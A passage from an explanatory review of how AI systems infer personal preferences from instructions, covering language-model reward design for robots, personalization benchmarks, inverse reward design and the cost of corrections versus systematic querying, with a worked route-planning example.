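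Individual cells also warrant caution because the published margins of error come from running one selected robot controller three times. They don't include the variation between separate searches, in which the language model would write different rewards. *Eureka*'s canter result has a margin of only 0.2 points, but a second search might have produced a quite different result.

Sadikoglu and colleagues' system keeps a record of every reward it has tried, and a video model describes what each trained robot did wrong. They removed first the record, then the video descriptions as well, and retested the system on the canter, crab crawl and spider creep. Average accuracy was 51.2% for the full system, 10.7% without the record, and 1.9% without either. The instruction and the language model stayed the same, so in this system, at least, the instruction alone produced very low accuracy, and the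 improvement came from looking at the results and trying again.

### Who judges the result?

The simulator can count footfalls but can't measure whether a robot looks like a crab, so Sadikoglu and colleagues also had three video models rate each robot from 1 to 5 on posture and leg coordination. Each model received the description, videos from three angles and some facts from the simulator, such as whether the robot had fallen. The search had not used any of these models. Averaged over seven tasks, the new system scored 4.14 and the best earlier method scored 3.56.

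These ratings were a poor guide to the gait itself. Yu and colleagues' method, which had the 3.56 average, scored only 9.8% on the trot in the simulator, while *Eureka* scored 79.6%. Yet the video models rated their trots almost equally, at 4.61 and 4.67. Another method scored 0.0% on the trot and still received 3.94. Sadikoglu and colleagues warn that the ratings alone "cannot establish correct coordination". This matters beyond robotics because many recent studies of personal preferences rely on language models as judges.

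People also compared the robots by watching two unlabelled videos, one from the new system and one from an earlier method, and choosing the video that better matched the description. Across the canter, crab crawl and spider creep, they preferred the new system in 51% to 63% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. These percentages exclude cases in which they saw no clear difference, and pool the results for all the earlier methods.

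That is a small lead. On the canter, three of the five earlier methods had simulator scores below 20%, so one might have expected people to reject them more often. On the crab crawl, people preferred the new system even though Xie and colleagues' method had the higher simulator score. The simulator, the video models and the human raters seem to measure different things. The human raters were also judging whether the robot fitted somebody else's description, so their ratings don't show what they would have wanted themselves.

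### Predicting what a particular person chooses

To test a preference function directly, researchers can infer it from what a person says about their preferences, then use it to predict a withheld set of that person's choices. The accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what most people choose and how consistently people choose. If 80% of travellers take the coast road, a planner that ignores every instruction and always predicts the coast road is right 80% of the time. With β at 5, the traveller picks the coast road over the motorway 85% of the time, so even a planner that knew their exact weights would be wrong in 15% of such choices.

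In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to turn a person's survey answers into a profile and predict the person's other answers from it. One dataset consists of simulated people with random tastes in spicy and vegetarian food, who choose so inconsistently that perfect knowledge of their tastes would give only 66% accuracy. The network reached 62.5%, close to that maximum.

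With real people, knowing the individual helped less, adding about two percentage points of accuracy. PrimeX is a survey of 858 Americans about medicine, science, risk and their general beliefs about the world. A person's own profile predicted 63.2% of the answers the researchers held back, compared with 61.5% for an average of other people's answers and 61.2% for another person's profile.

The benefit was larger in the World Values Survey, a long questionnaire on topics such as religion, politics and ethics. The researchers had about 130 answers per person, far more than most users would give a route planner, and a person's own profile beat somebody else's by 8.7 points. One likely reason is that the questions overlap more, so someone's answer about prayer is good evidence of their answer on the importance of God.

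Xu and colleagues also tried putting the survey answers in the prompt of a language model, Llama-3-8B. This worked about as well on PrimeX as using the profile to adjust the model's internal activity, but it was 2.6 points worse on the World Values Survey. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so a current model might make better use of the same answers. Personal information can also lower accuracy. On PrimeX questions where someone held the majority view, steering the model towards their inferred values sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

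Survey answers are an indirect substitute for an instruction. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a closer substitute, the PRISM dataset's descriptions of what each user prefers. Including these descriptions in the prompt consistently improved how accurately OpenAI's o3 model scored responses. The gain was among the largest when o3 inferred what sort of person the user was before scoring the response.

The improvement need not come from knowing the individual, though. A user's description could have helped o3 by mentioning things that most people like. Comparing prompts with and without the description can't rule this out. Xu and colleagues used a better control, giving the model a different person's profile. If that profile helps just as much, the improvement comes from information about people in general rather than about the particular user.

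Benchmarks suggest that recent models still often misjudge what a user prefers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can pick the response that suits a particular user. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. Near-perfect scores were possible with ideal information, so noise in the benchmark doesn't explain the shortfall. Models without the user's profile also did better than chance, because a response that suits one user is often a good response in general, so part of the 76% again reflects general taste.

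*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares model scores with human ratings of personalised responses. Strong model judges such as GPT-5.4 reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Small models trained on such ratings did no better. But the human raters agreed only moderately with each other and were rating responses written for someone else, so a model could disagree with them and still be right about the user.

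### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Language models can fail to follow a preference even when the user has stated it clearly. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,000 preferences, each expressed in three ways, with questions for which an ordinary answer would probably violate them. For example, a user says that they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. When ten turns of unrelated conversation separated the preference from the question, most of the models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

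The models still had the information but often failed to use it without a reminder. In a test on restaurant recommendations, OpenAI's o1-preview followed 50% of preferences after ten turns, and 98% when the prompt included a sentence reminding it to consider what the user had said. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reminder raised the figure from 7% to 91%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The designs that turn instructions into rewards avoid most of this problem because they put the instruction right next to the question. The experiment still shows that noticing that a preference applies is a different ability from following it on request.

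Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, looked at what happens when models try to adapt their explanations to a user. They tested 21 models on ten sets of problems in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Language models invented the users, and gave each one a few weighted preferences, such as plain language or reassurance. The score for a response *r* is

$$\sum_j w_j \, g_j(r, v_j)$$

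where *v* is what the user wants on attribute *j*, *g* is a grade of up to 5 for how well the response provides it, and the weights *w* add up to 1. If reassurance has a weight of 0.7 and a grade of 4, and plain language has a weight of 0.3 and a grade of 2, the response scores 3.4.

Each model answered with no information about the user, with the full list of preferences, and after asking the user up to five questions. The result is the score after asking, rescaled so that the score with no information counts as 0 and the score with the full list counts as 100. If a model scores 3.0 with no information, 4.0 with the full list and 2.8 after asking, its result is −20. The result was negative in 29.0% of the combinations of model and task, so in those cases the user would have been better off with a generic answer.

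That figure measures how well models find out preferences. It is unsuitable for judging how well they use preferences they already know, because the rescaling sets the score with the full list to 100 however badly the model used it. Accuracy on the underlying problems is more informative here, and it fell from 65.2% without any information to 61.8% with the full list. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the loss was 12.1%. A model told exactly how a user likes things explained may become less likely to get the answer right. These results all rely on simulated users and grades from language models, and the preferences concern style more than content.

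### Whether the model has one preference function at all

The methods in this field assume that the language model's judgements about a person are consistent with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about money in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Suppose the model estimates that the traveller would pay $20 to take the coast road and $12 to take the motorway. The traveller should then accept $8 to switch from the coast road to the motorway. If the model answers $15 when asked about the switch directly, no single preference function can produce all three numbers. Ford and colleagues measured how far a model's answers depart from the best-fitting consistent function, and concluded that no single function can faithfully summarise them.

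This affects the designs from the previous section differently. When a model outputs weights, the planner's comparisons between roads are always consistent with each other because they all use the same weighted sum. But the weights may favor a different road from the one the same model would output if prompted to choose between the two directly. Checking both answers against the user's real choices would show which was better, but the instruction alone can't provide that check.

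An instruction can be truthful but too imprecise for a model to infer preferences accurately. In one experiment with simulated food preferences, Xu and colleagues wrote prompts from each simulated person's true tastes, such as "this user strongly loves bold heat and somewhat prefers plant-based dishes". A language model then recommended food, and the researchers computed how likely the person was to prefer its recommendation to a generic one. Their own system, which had seen only the person's past choices, scored 4.4 percentage points higher than the prompted model. When they added the exact numbers to the prompt, such as +0.9 for spiciness and +0.4 for vegetarian food, the two approaches tied. The evidence is weak because there were only 23 simulated people, but it suggests that "strongly" and "somewhat" left out information the model needed.

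## What does an instruction leave undecided?

Suppose a traveller asks for a route that is "safe and scenic, moderate on speed", and the planner needs weights that add up to 1. Weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for scenery and 0.2 for speed fit the instruction, but so do weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The planner has two routes to choose from:

| | Safety | Scenery | Speed | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
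|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route 1** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| **Route 2** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The first set of weights favours Route 1 and the second favours Route 2. Both routes are equally fast, so the choice depends only on safety and scenery. Route 1 is 0.3 better on safety and 0.4 worse on scenery, so it is the better choice only if the weight on safety is more than a third larger than the weight on scenery. The traveller mentioned both but didn't compare them, so a planner could parse every word correctly and still choose the wrong route.

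Even a perfect reader can only assign probabilities to the two sets of weights. If each has a 50% chance of being right, Route 2 is the better choice, with an average score of 0.66 against 0.62, but it is still the wrong route half the time.

Li and colleagues use the term task ambiguity for cases where more than one task fits what the user has told the model. In their example, someone who says they enjoy reading about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve.

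In one version of their method, Mahmud and colleagues represent this kind of uncertainty by prompting the language model for a range for each weight and treating all weights within the ranges as equally likely. Ranges of 0.3 to 0.5 for both safety and scenery would include both sets of weights above. But if the model returned 0.39 to 0.41, the ranges would exclude both sets, and nobody could detect the mistake from the instruction alone. Asking for single weights many times has a similar weakness. The spread measures how much the model's answers vary, but the preferences of travellers who write the same sentence may vary much more.

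### Five sources of the gap

People leave details out of instructions even when they know them. The 2025 paper *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites an experiment in which people who had to pass on complete instructions through a chat window conveyed every detail only 34% of the time. Trade-offs are especially easy to omit, since everyday language has few ways of saying that safety matters 1.3 times as much as scenery. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, each of the eight weights had one of five values, which allows 390,625 combinations. A player who stated two weights exactly would still leave 15,625 possible combinations. The researchers calculated that a system that knows one weight exactly and nothing about the others picks the best of three flights 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Knowing four weights raises this to only 65%.

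Other omissions concern situations the speaker didn't foresee. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice. Each prompt stated half of its task's requirements, and they checked whether models also met the other half. Models reliably met 41.1% of the unstated requirements overall, 70.7% of those about format, and only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. People are also likely to forget these conditional requirements, because nothing reminds them until the condition arises.

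Some qualities are hard to put into words. For "walk gracefully", Yu and colleagues suggest letting users show the robot a video of what they want. That would help, but a video of a graceful dog shows its speed, posture and the order of its steps, and the system would still have to work out which of these the user cared about. A precise description isn't always enough either, as the failed canters in Sadikoglu and colleagues' tests showed.

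Users may also misdescribe what they want. One of Li and colleagues' participants stated a rule for valid email addresses and later accepted an address that broke it. An influential view in psychology, which goes back to Nisbett and Wilson, holds that people are largely unaware of why they choose as they do. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found more self-knowledge than this view predicts. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each with nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The correlation between the reported weights and those that best explained people's choices was, on average, 0.80 or more for homes and 0.57 for films.

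Those participants had just made 100 choices, though, while the traveller writes an instruction before seeing any routes. People also did worse in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. Using the weights parents stated instead of those implied by their choices would have changed 16% of the decisions. Only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants chose by weighing all the attributes and adding the results, as the planner does. The rest used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. A weighted sum may therefore be the wrong kind of preference function for some people, even if they report their weights honestly.

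A language model has to fill the gaps in an instruction with something, and the natural choice is whatever most people want. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes this choice explicit in Nous, a system that helps people design scientific diagrams. Nous takes its initial probabilities for what a user wants from the frequencies of different features in 1,000 published figures. If 70% of those figures ran from left to right, Nous would start with a 70% probability that the user wanted this layout. It then asks questions, but a system that stopped at the first guess would give everyone the majority's layout.

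How much harm this does depends on how much people differ. Across Li and colleagues' test questions, people's yes-or-no answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, equivalent to a split of about 77% to 23%. If every question split that way, always predicting the majority's answer would be wrong about 23% of the time. The 2026 position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that such mistakes fall unevenly, because models trained on pooled preferences favour English-speaking, Western and educated people.

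A model's defaults can also change without any change in the user. Yang and colleagues found that one update to GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to write easy-to-skim text when not prompted to.

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

A planner can take an instruction seriously without treating it as a complete account of what the person wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even when an engineer writes down an exact reward function, a robot should treat it as evidence about what the engineer wants and consider which situations the engineer had in mind.

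In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the robot where there is no lava and doesn't think to mention it. When the robot later comes across lava, it may drive straight in if it takes her reward literally. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in all of Alice's tests, so the reward she wrote is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

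To formalise this, let *w̃* be the weights that Alice wrote, *w*\* the weights she really holds, and *M̃* the environment she had in mind. The assumption is that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big)$$

Here *φ*(*ξ*) lists the features of a trajectory *ξ*, such as how many squares of grass or lava it crosses. The expectation averages over the trajectories *π* that the robot would take in *M̃* if it followed *w̃*, and *β* sets how good Alice is at designing rewards. This means Alice tends to write weights that make the robot behave well, by her real standards, in the places she is thinking of. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over *w*\*. No trajectory in *M̃* crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero, and the robot's beliefs about that weight stay as they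 were before Alice wrote anything.

To plan cautiously, the robot then draws several sets of weights from the posterior and looks for the trajectory with the best worst-case score. With the traveller's two sets of weights, this rule would choose Route 2, because the lower of its two scores is 0.64, compared with 0.57 for Route 1. In simulated grid worlds, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally.

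A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. The method can also fail if the true reward is not among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it with rewards they had generated themselves, without any human designers. They expected follow-up queries to the designer to be key to solving the problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) continued this line of work.

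An instruction is usually much vaguer than a reward function, so the argument should apply to it at least as strongly. Lin and colleagues developed a version for language. They assume that people choose their words for two purposes, which are to get the right flight now and to describe what they like in general. If *u* is what the person says, *θ* their weights and *M* the flights on offer, then

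$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The researchers set *α* to 0.5, giving both purposes equal weight. The first term lets the system learn about features the person never mentioned. If someone asks for "one stop that is short" and the flight that fits also arrives late, it becomes somewhat more likely that they like arriving late, or at least don't mind it much. The second term captures what can be learned from the words themselves, in this case about stops.

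Lin and colleagues tested the inferred weights on 1,000 new sets of three flights. They identified the best flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that used only the words and 52.8% for one that used only the flight the words referred to. The 59.1% result is slightly worse than knowing three of the eight weights exactly, even though the test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. Words were most useful early on, because people tend to mention their strongest likes and dislikes and then often repeat them, while each new flight adds evidence about all the features.

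A current language model would probably read the messages better than the small 2018 model used in this experiment, but some of them are ambiguous to any reader. As Lin and colleagues point out, someone who names JetBlue may only be using the name to identify a flight.

### What context, memory and better models can add

A planner rarely has only the instruction to go on. In software, the missing information is often already in the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something the task turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that retries payments after a timeout. The shop's records show that most payments that timed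 out still went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

Models still miss much of this evidence. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which an agent could discover every missing requirement by investigating. Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had first-attempt completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with a partial instruction than with a full one. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence rather than a complete specification raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 percentage points. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on requests such as deleting old documents to free up space, where the user obviously wants to keep anything important. The best model met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of scenarios, although the researchers had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed.

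Better models should therefore close a good part of the gap. But the missing requirements in these tests are mostly ones any sensible user would agree with, such as not charging customers twice. The planner can learn from the road data that a pass is icy, but not how much scenery this traveller would give up to avoid it.

The planner could look for that in what it remembers about the traveller. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues tested a research assistant that infers a scientist's interests from papers the scientist selects. In interviews, 21 users found 73% of its profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory. They also identified nine kinds of error that automated judges had missed, such as overstating the user's expertise or treating something true of a few papers as true of the person. Memory can also narrow what a model offers. In *Evaluating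 the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), models left out more useful options when they had a user's profile or past conversations.

Even an accurate memory may not contain the right evidence. Suppose the planner remembers that the traveller once chose the coast road over the motorway. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the coast road scores 0.75 and the motorway 0.69. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, they score 0.77 and 0.55. Both sets of weights favour the coast road, so under the Bradley–Terry model with β at 5, this choice raises the probability of the second set from 50% to only 57%. A stronger model might calculate that figure more reliably, but it would still need more evidence about the traveller to be more certain.

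Sometimes that evidence doesn't exist yet. A traveller who has never had to give up safety for scenery may not know what they would choose until they see Route 1 next to Route 2. They may also want something different today because a child is in the car, and records of past trips wouldn't show that. A user who can recognise a graceful walk but can't describe one needs to see some walks first.

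## What does the lack of a querying strategy cost?

Mahmud and colleagues criticise prompting-based methods in one sentence, so the reader has to fill in the reasoning. An instruction leaves out part of what the person wants, and some of what is missing affects which behaviour is best. On this reading, a system that never chooses a question to ask can find the missing information only through taxing supervision, in which the person watches what it does and objects, or heavy computation, in which a computer tries out many candidate rewards.

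The gaps are real, but the argument overlooks a third way of handling them, which is for the system to guess, leaving the gaps undiscovered. Kwon and colleagues' judge and Hwang and colleagues' prompted weights both rely on a single statement from the user, with no corrections and no search for a better reward, so the traveller does no extra work but may get the wrong road.

Another problem with the argument is that search can't replace an answer. A computer can try out hundreds of rewards, but identifying the ones this traveller would like requires some measure of the traveller's preferences, which has to come from a person.

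Finally, the argument assumes that answering questions is easier than making corrections, which depends on the questions. The template that Yu and colleagues wrote for their four-legged robot has 40 blanks for numbers, from the tilt of the torso to the share of time each foot spends in the air. Users are unlikely to want to answer a question about every blank, so a system that asks questions has to pick the few that matter.

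### Weighing effort against accuracy

Li and colleagues' objective offers a way to work out when a question is worth asking. In full, a good procedure minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,a \cdot C(s) + b \cdot A(f, \hat{f}(s))\,\big], \qquad A(f,\hat{f}) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|f(x) - \hat{f}(x)\big|$$

*C* is again the person's effort and *A* the system's error, weighted by *a* and *b*. The first average is over people, each with their own preferences *f*. The second is over the specifications *s* that the procedure might get from the same person, who could word things differently on another day. *A* is the average gap, over test cases *x*, between the person's judgement *f*(*x*) and the system's prediction. If *x* is a pair of roads, and *f*(*x*) is 1 when the traveller would take the first and 0 otherwise, *A* is the share of pairs the planner gets wrong.

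Suppose the planner picks the wrong road 25% of the time from the instruction alone, and 15% of the time after a minute of questions. If effort is measured in minutes, *a* is 1. If the traveller finds a wrong road as bad as losing 20 minutes, *b* is 20. The expected loss per trip is then 0.25 × 20 = 5 minutes without questions and 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 minutes with them, so the planner should ask. If a wrong road is only as bad as losing 5 minutes, the expected loss is 1.25 minutes without questions and 1.75 with them, so the planner should not ask. But if the traveller makes three such trips with the same preferences, the planner only has to ask once. The totals are then 3.75 minutes without questions and 3.25 with them, so it should ask.

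Writing an instruction can also take effort without improving the model's predictions. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, people wrote a short paragraph about which email addresses a website should accept. With these paragraphs, GPT-4 predicted the writers' judgements slightly less well than it did with no information about them. The drop may be noise, but the paragraphs certainly didn't help.

The objective has no term for computation. A designer could add one, but it would need its own weight, because the person who answers the questions is often not the one who pays for the computing.

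### Eight instructions to two robots

Yu and colleagues give two examples of a person steering a robot over several turns. In one, the person first has the robot get up on its hind legs, then says that its front paws don't need to be at any particular height, and then asks for a moonwalk. The system gets the moonwalk wrong, so in the fourth instruction the person explains that the robot should walk backward at 0.5 metres per second while its feet swing as if it were moving forward.

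A question could have replaced only part of this exchange. Before moving, the system could have asked which way the body should travel and how fast, but someone would still have had to ask for the moonwalk.

In the other example, a user gets a robot arm to put an apple in a drawer with four instructions: open the drawer, put the apple inside, let go of it and move the hand away, and close the drawer. The user had to break the task into steps because the system could pursue only one reward at a time, not because of a mistake that a question could have prevented. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) later removed this limit by letting the language model chain several rewards together.

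Only one of the eight instructions, the last one for the moonwalk, clearly corrects a misunderstanding. But the researchers gave the instructions themselves, and they had written the template and knew what the system could do. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would have to correct the system.

Engineers do the rest of the human work. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the system to compare it with their own, they had to write a template, a list of reward functions, and the code behind each function. They needed one set for each of the nine environments in one benchmark, and a shared set for the 20 tasks in the other. They warn that these choices can drastically affect how well the system performs. Asking the user better questions would not have reduced this work, because engineers do it before anyone uses the system.

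### The price of *Eureka*'s search

For each environment, *Eureka* runs five searches that try up to 400 candidate rewards in total. It trains a simulated robot once with each candidate that doesn't crash, then five more times with the final reward to get a reliable score. A search took Ma and colleagues less than a day on a machine with eight A100s, Nvidia processors often used for AI. Five searches in a row on that machine would take less than five days, and all 29 environments less than 145 days. The researchers say four older processors would also be enough, which puts a search within reach of a university group.

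The search is more efficient than plain trial and error. In one test, Ma and colleagues had the language model write 32 rewards without giving it any training results. The best of these did worse than the best reward after two rounds of 16, where the model was given the first round's results before writing the second.

None of this requires supervision if someone has already written a fitness function. But some behaviour is hard to specify mathematically, such as "running in a stable gait", an example Ma and colleagues give. They bring in a person for such cases, and their running humanoid example shows what that person has to do.

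The person commented after each training run. The first robot moved forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running, and the next robot alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. The person then asked for upright running, and the third robot hopped on one foot. The person objected to the hopping, and GPT-4 wrote a fourth program that penalised uneven use of the legs but left out an earlier penalty for a low torso. In the fourth comment, the person asked for that penalty back.

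Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that the person wouldn't need any expertise. But the fourth comment refers to a change in the reward function, so the person apparently had to read the code, or at least GPT-4's summary of it, to write it.

The process needed only five reward programs and four comments to reach the gait that most of the 20 viewers preferred to the one from the automatic search, which used hundreds of training runs. But the automatic search was optimizing for speed, and it did produce the faster robot. A fair test of whether human input saves computation would give both methods the same goal. The experiment also covers only one robot and one series of comments.

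Questions might not have helped with the humanoid either. Almost anyone who wants a robot to run would rather it didn't squat-jump, waddle or hop, so if GPT-4 had asked whether the robot should stay upright, the answer would have revealed nothing about this particular person's preferences. GPT-4 needed information about how the robot was moving, and a model that could watch the video might have written the first three comments itself.

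### Who pays, and how often

The costs differ in who bears them and in how often they come up again:

| Cost | Who bears it | When it recurs | Would well-chosen queries reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Template and reward terms** (Yu and colleagues) | Engineers | With each new type of robot | No |
| **Corrections** (Yu and colleagues) | The user | With each new task | Partly |
| **Fitness function** (Ma and colleagues) | Engineers | With each new task | Perhaps, if a person's answers could replace it |
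| **Training runs** (Ma and colleagues) | Whoever pays for the processors | With each new search | Probably not by much |
| **Comments on the gait** (Ma and colleagues) | The user | After each training run | Partly |

With a fitness function in place, *Eureka* therefore costs mostly computation, while Yu and colleagues' system costs mostly people's time.

When preferences are personal, *Eureka* can also need more computation and more human input as the number of users grows. If 1,000 owners of the same robot each wanted a different gait, the engineers would still write only one template, but *Eureka* would need a new search for every owner. Each search would also need either a fitness function for that owner's taste or the owner's comments on the results, and the owner would have to wait for a robot to train before there was anything to comment on.

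### Measuring the burden

Mahmud and colleagues call the supervision taxing but don't measure how taxing it is. Liang and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They built on Yu and colleagues' system and had people without robotics expertise teach 78 tasks to five kinds of robot through a chat window. Users could write whatever they liked, watched a simulation of the robot after each message, and marked the session as a success or a failure at the end.

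Successful sessions took two to three turns on average, and failed sessions took five to six. The median turn lasted 56 seconds, so a success took the user two or three minutes and a failure about five. A few minutes is not much for one task, though it would add up for someone with dozens of tasks to teach. The failures seem worse, since those users spent twice as long and had no result at the end.

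The user spent most of the time watching the robot, while the language model needed only two or three seconds to write its code. Counting the words typed would therefore have missed most of the effort of specification here. Asking a question that the user can answer before the robot moves would save some of this watching, but asking the user to compare two robot movements would add to it.

Liang and colleagues reduced the number of corrections without having the system ask anything. They trained the language model on records of earlier sessions to predict how a conversation would continue. When a user wrote a message, the model generated several possible continuations, including the user's likely replies, and the system used the next step from the most promising one. The average number of corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9, saving about half a minute at 56 seconds a turn. Users also succeeded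 26.9% more often on tasks that were not in the training data.

The researchers assigned the tasks that these users taught, so the study measures how much work it takes to get a robot to do a known task. That may be quite different from the work of conveying a personal preference. The two overlap because, as Liang and colleagues point out, "move a bit to the left" can mean different distances to different people. Li and colleagues measured effort differently, by asking participants to rate how mentally demanding each method was from 1 to 7.

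The AAAI version of *MAPLE* doesn't test the criticism directly. Mahmud and colleagues compare their system with B-REX, which learns from comparisons and ignores language, and with a version of B-REX that chooses its queries. The experiments don't include *Eureka* or Yu and colleagues' system. All the users are simulated, and the researchers leave studies with real people to future work. Their results can show that language helps a system that learns from comparisons, but not that a prompted model without queries makes more work for users.

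One of their findings favours plain instructions. In the route-planning experiment, language alone was "almost sufficient" to get the direction of the weights right, meaning the ratios between them. Answers to queries did more to correct the overall size of the weights, but that size doesn't affect which route is best.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Mahmud and colleagues based the instructions on the simulated users' true weights, so the instructions are probably more complete than a real traveller's would be. They also picked the queries at random in this experiment to isolate the effect of language, and better queries might have improved the direction too.

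### Corrections compared with questions

Defenders of correction can reply that people give more information when they can say anything than when they answer a fixed question. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument against pairwise comparisons. A choice between two robot movements gives at most one bit of information, whereas someone who watches a single movement and says "move farther from the stove" names a feature and the direction in which it should change.

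Their system infers from such a comment that the person would prefer a version of the movement that stays farther from the stove. It also infers that they would prefer this version to a faster or higher one, because they could have asked for those and didn't. If there were ten possible corrections, all equally likely beforehand, naming one would provide at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information.

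In a study with a real robot, people rated the method 23.9% higher on average than learning from comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. That advantage is much smaller than the ratio of 3.3 bits to one would suggest, perhaps because thinking of a comment takes longer than picking a video. Comparisons can also be made more productive. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an interactive display of groups of behaviours led to better results than pairs in seven of ten sessions with equal feedback time.

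In the robot study, though, people gave their corrections when the system showed them a movement and asked for a comment. That request is a query with an open answer, and something still has to decide which movement to show. The study is therefore good evidence for letting people answer in words, but a system with a querying strategy can do that too.

How much a comment reveals also depends on what the person has just seen. Suppose the planner shows the traveller Route 1, rated 0.9 for safety, 0.4 for scenery and 0.5 for speed, and the traveller asks for the improvement that would raise the score most. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, perfect safety would add 0.05 to the score, perfect scenery 0.18 and perfect speed 0.10. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the gains would be 0.03, 0.30 and 0.10. The traveller asks for more scenery in both cases, so the comment doesn't help the planner tell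 which set of weights is right. Asking the traveller to choose between Route 1 and Route 2 could reveal slightly more. If they picked Route 2, the probability of the second set would rise from 50% to 58% with β at 5.

Corrections are also less useful if the system doesn't retain them. In simulations, Yang and colleagues first tried a version that applied each comment to the latest movement and ignored earlier comments. The movements improved but never became optimal, and the researchers explain that the robot could get stuck in a loop between good ones. The missing torso penalty in the humanoid experiment looks like a similar problem. A system that keeps a posterior over preference functions is less prone to this, because every answer continues to affect its estimate. To choose questions, a system also needs some record of what it has learned, although a record alone is not a querying strategy.

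Volunteered comments can cover things that a fixed list of questions misses, such as a passenger who gets carsick on winding roads. But people mostly comment on what they have seen. A traveller who is happy with the coast road has no reason to say that they would never drive over an icy mountain pass, because the planner hasn't suggested one. The planner could ask in advance if it had a way to work out that the traveller's view of icy passes is the unknown preference most likely to change the route.

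## What counts as a systematic querying strategy?

To decide whether to ask the traveller about icy passes, scenery or speed, a planner has to compare the questions before it asks any of them. Researchers in statistics and robotics worked on this problem long before anyone prompted a language model for preferences. Their methods have four parts:

1. a set of candidate preference functions, each with a probability
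2. a model of how people answer, which gives the chance of each answer under each candidate
3. an acquisition function, which scores the possible queries so that the system can ask the best one
4. a stopping rule.

A planner with only the first two parts could show the traveller 20 random pairs of roads and still learn good weights, but it wouldn't use what it learned from one pair to choose the next.

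### Scoring a question before asking it

Suppose the instruction is "safe and scenic, moderate on speed", and the planner starts with four candidate sets of weights, each with a probability of 25%. The table shows which route a traveller with each set would prefer in three comparisons. The coast road, the motorway and Routes 1 and 2 have the same ratings as in the earlier examples. The last comparison is between Route 1 and the same route with roadworks, which make it slower but change nothing else.

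| Weights for safety, scenery, speed | Route 1 or Route 2? | Coast road or motorway? | Route 1 with or without roadworks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6, 0.2, 0.2** | Route 1 | Motorway | Without |
| **0.5, 0.3, 0.2** | Route 1 | Coast road | Without |
| **0.3, 0.5, 0.2** | Route 2 | Coast road | Without |
| **0.2, 0.6, 0.2** | Route 2 | Coast road | Without |

After an answer *q* to a query *Q*, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each set of weights *ω*:

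$$P(\omega \mid Q, q) = \frac{P(q \mid Q, \omega)\,P(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} P(q \mid Q, \omega')\,P(\omega')}$$

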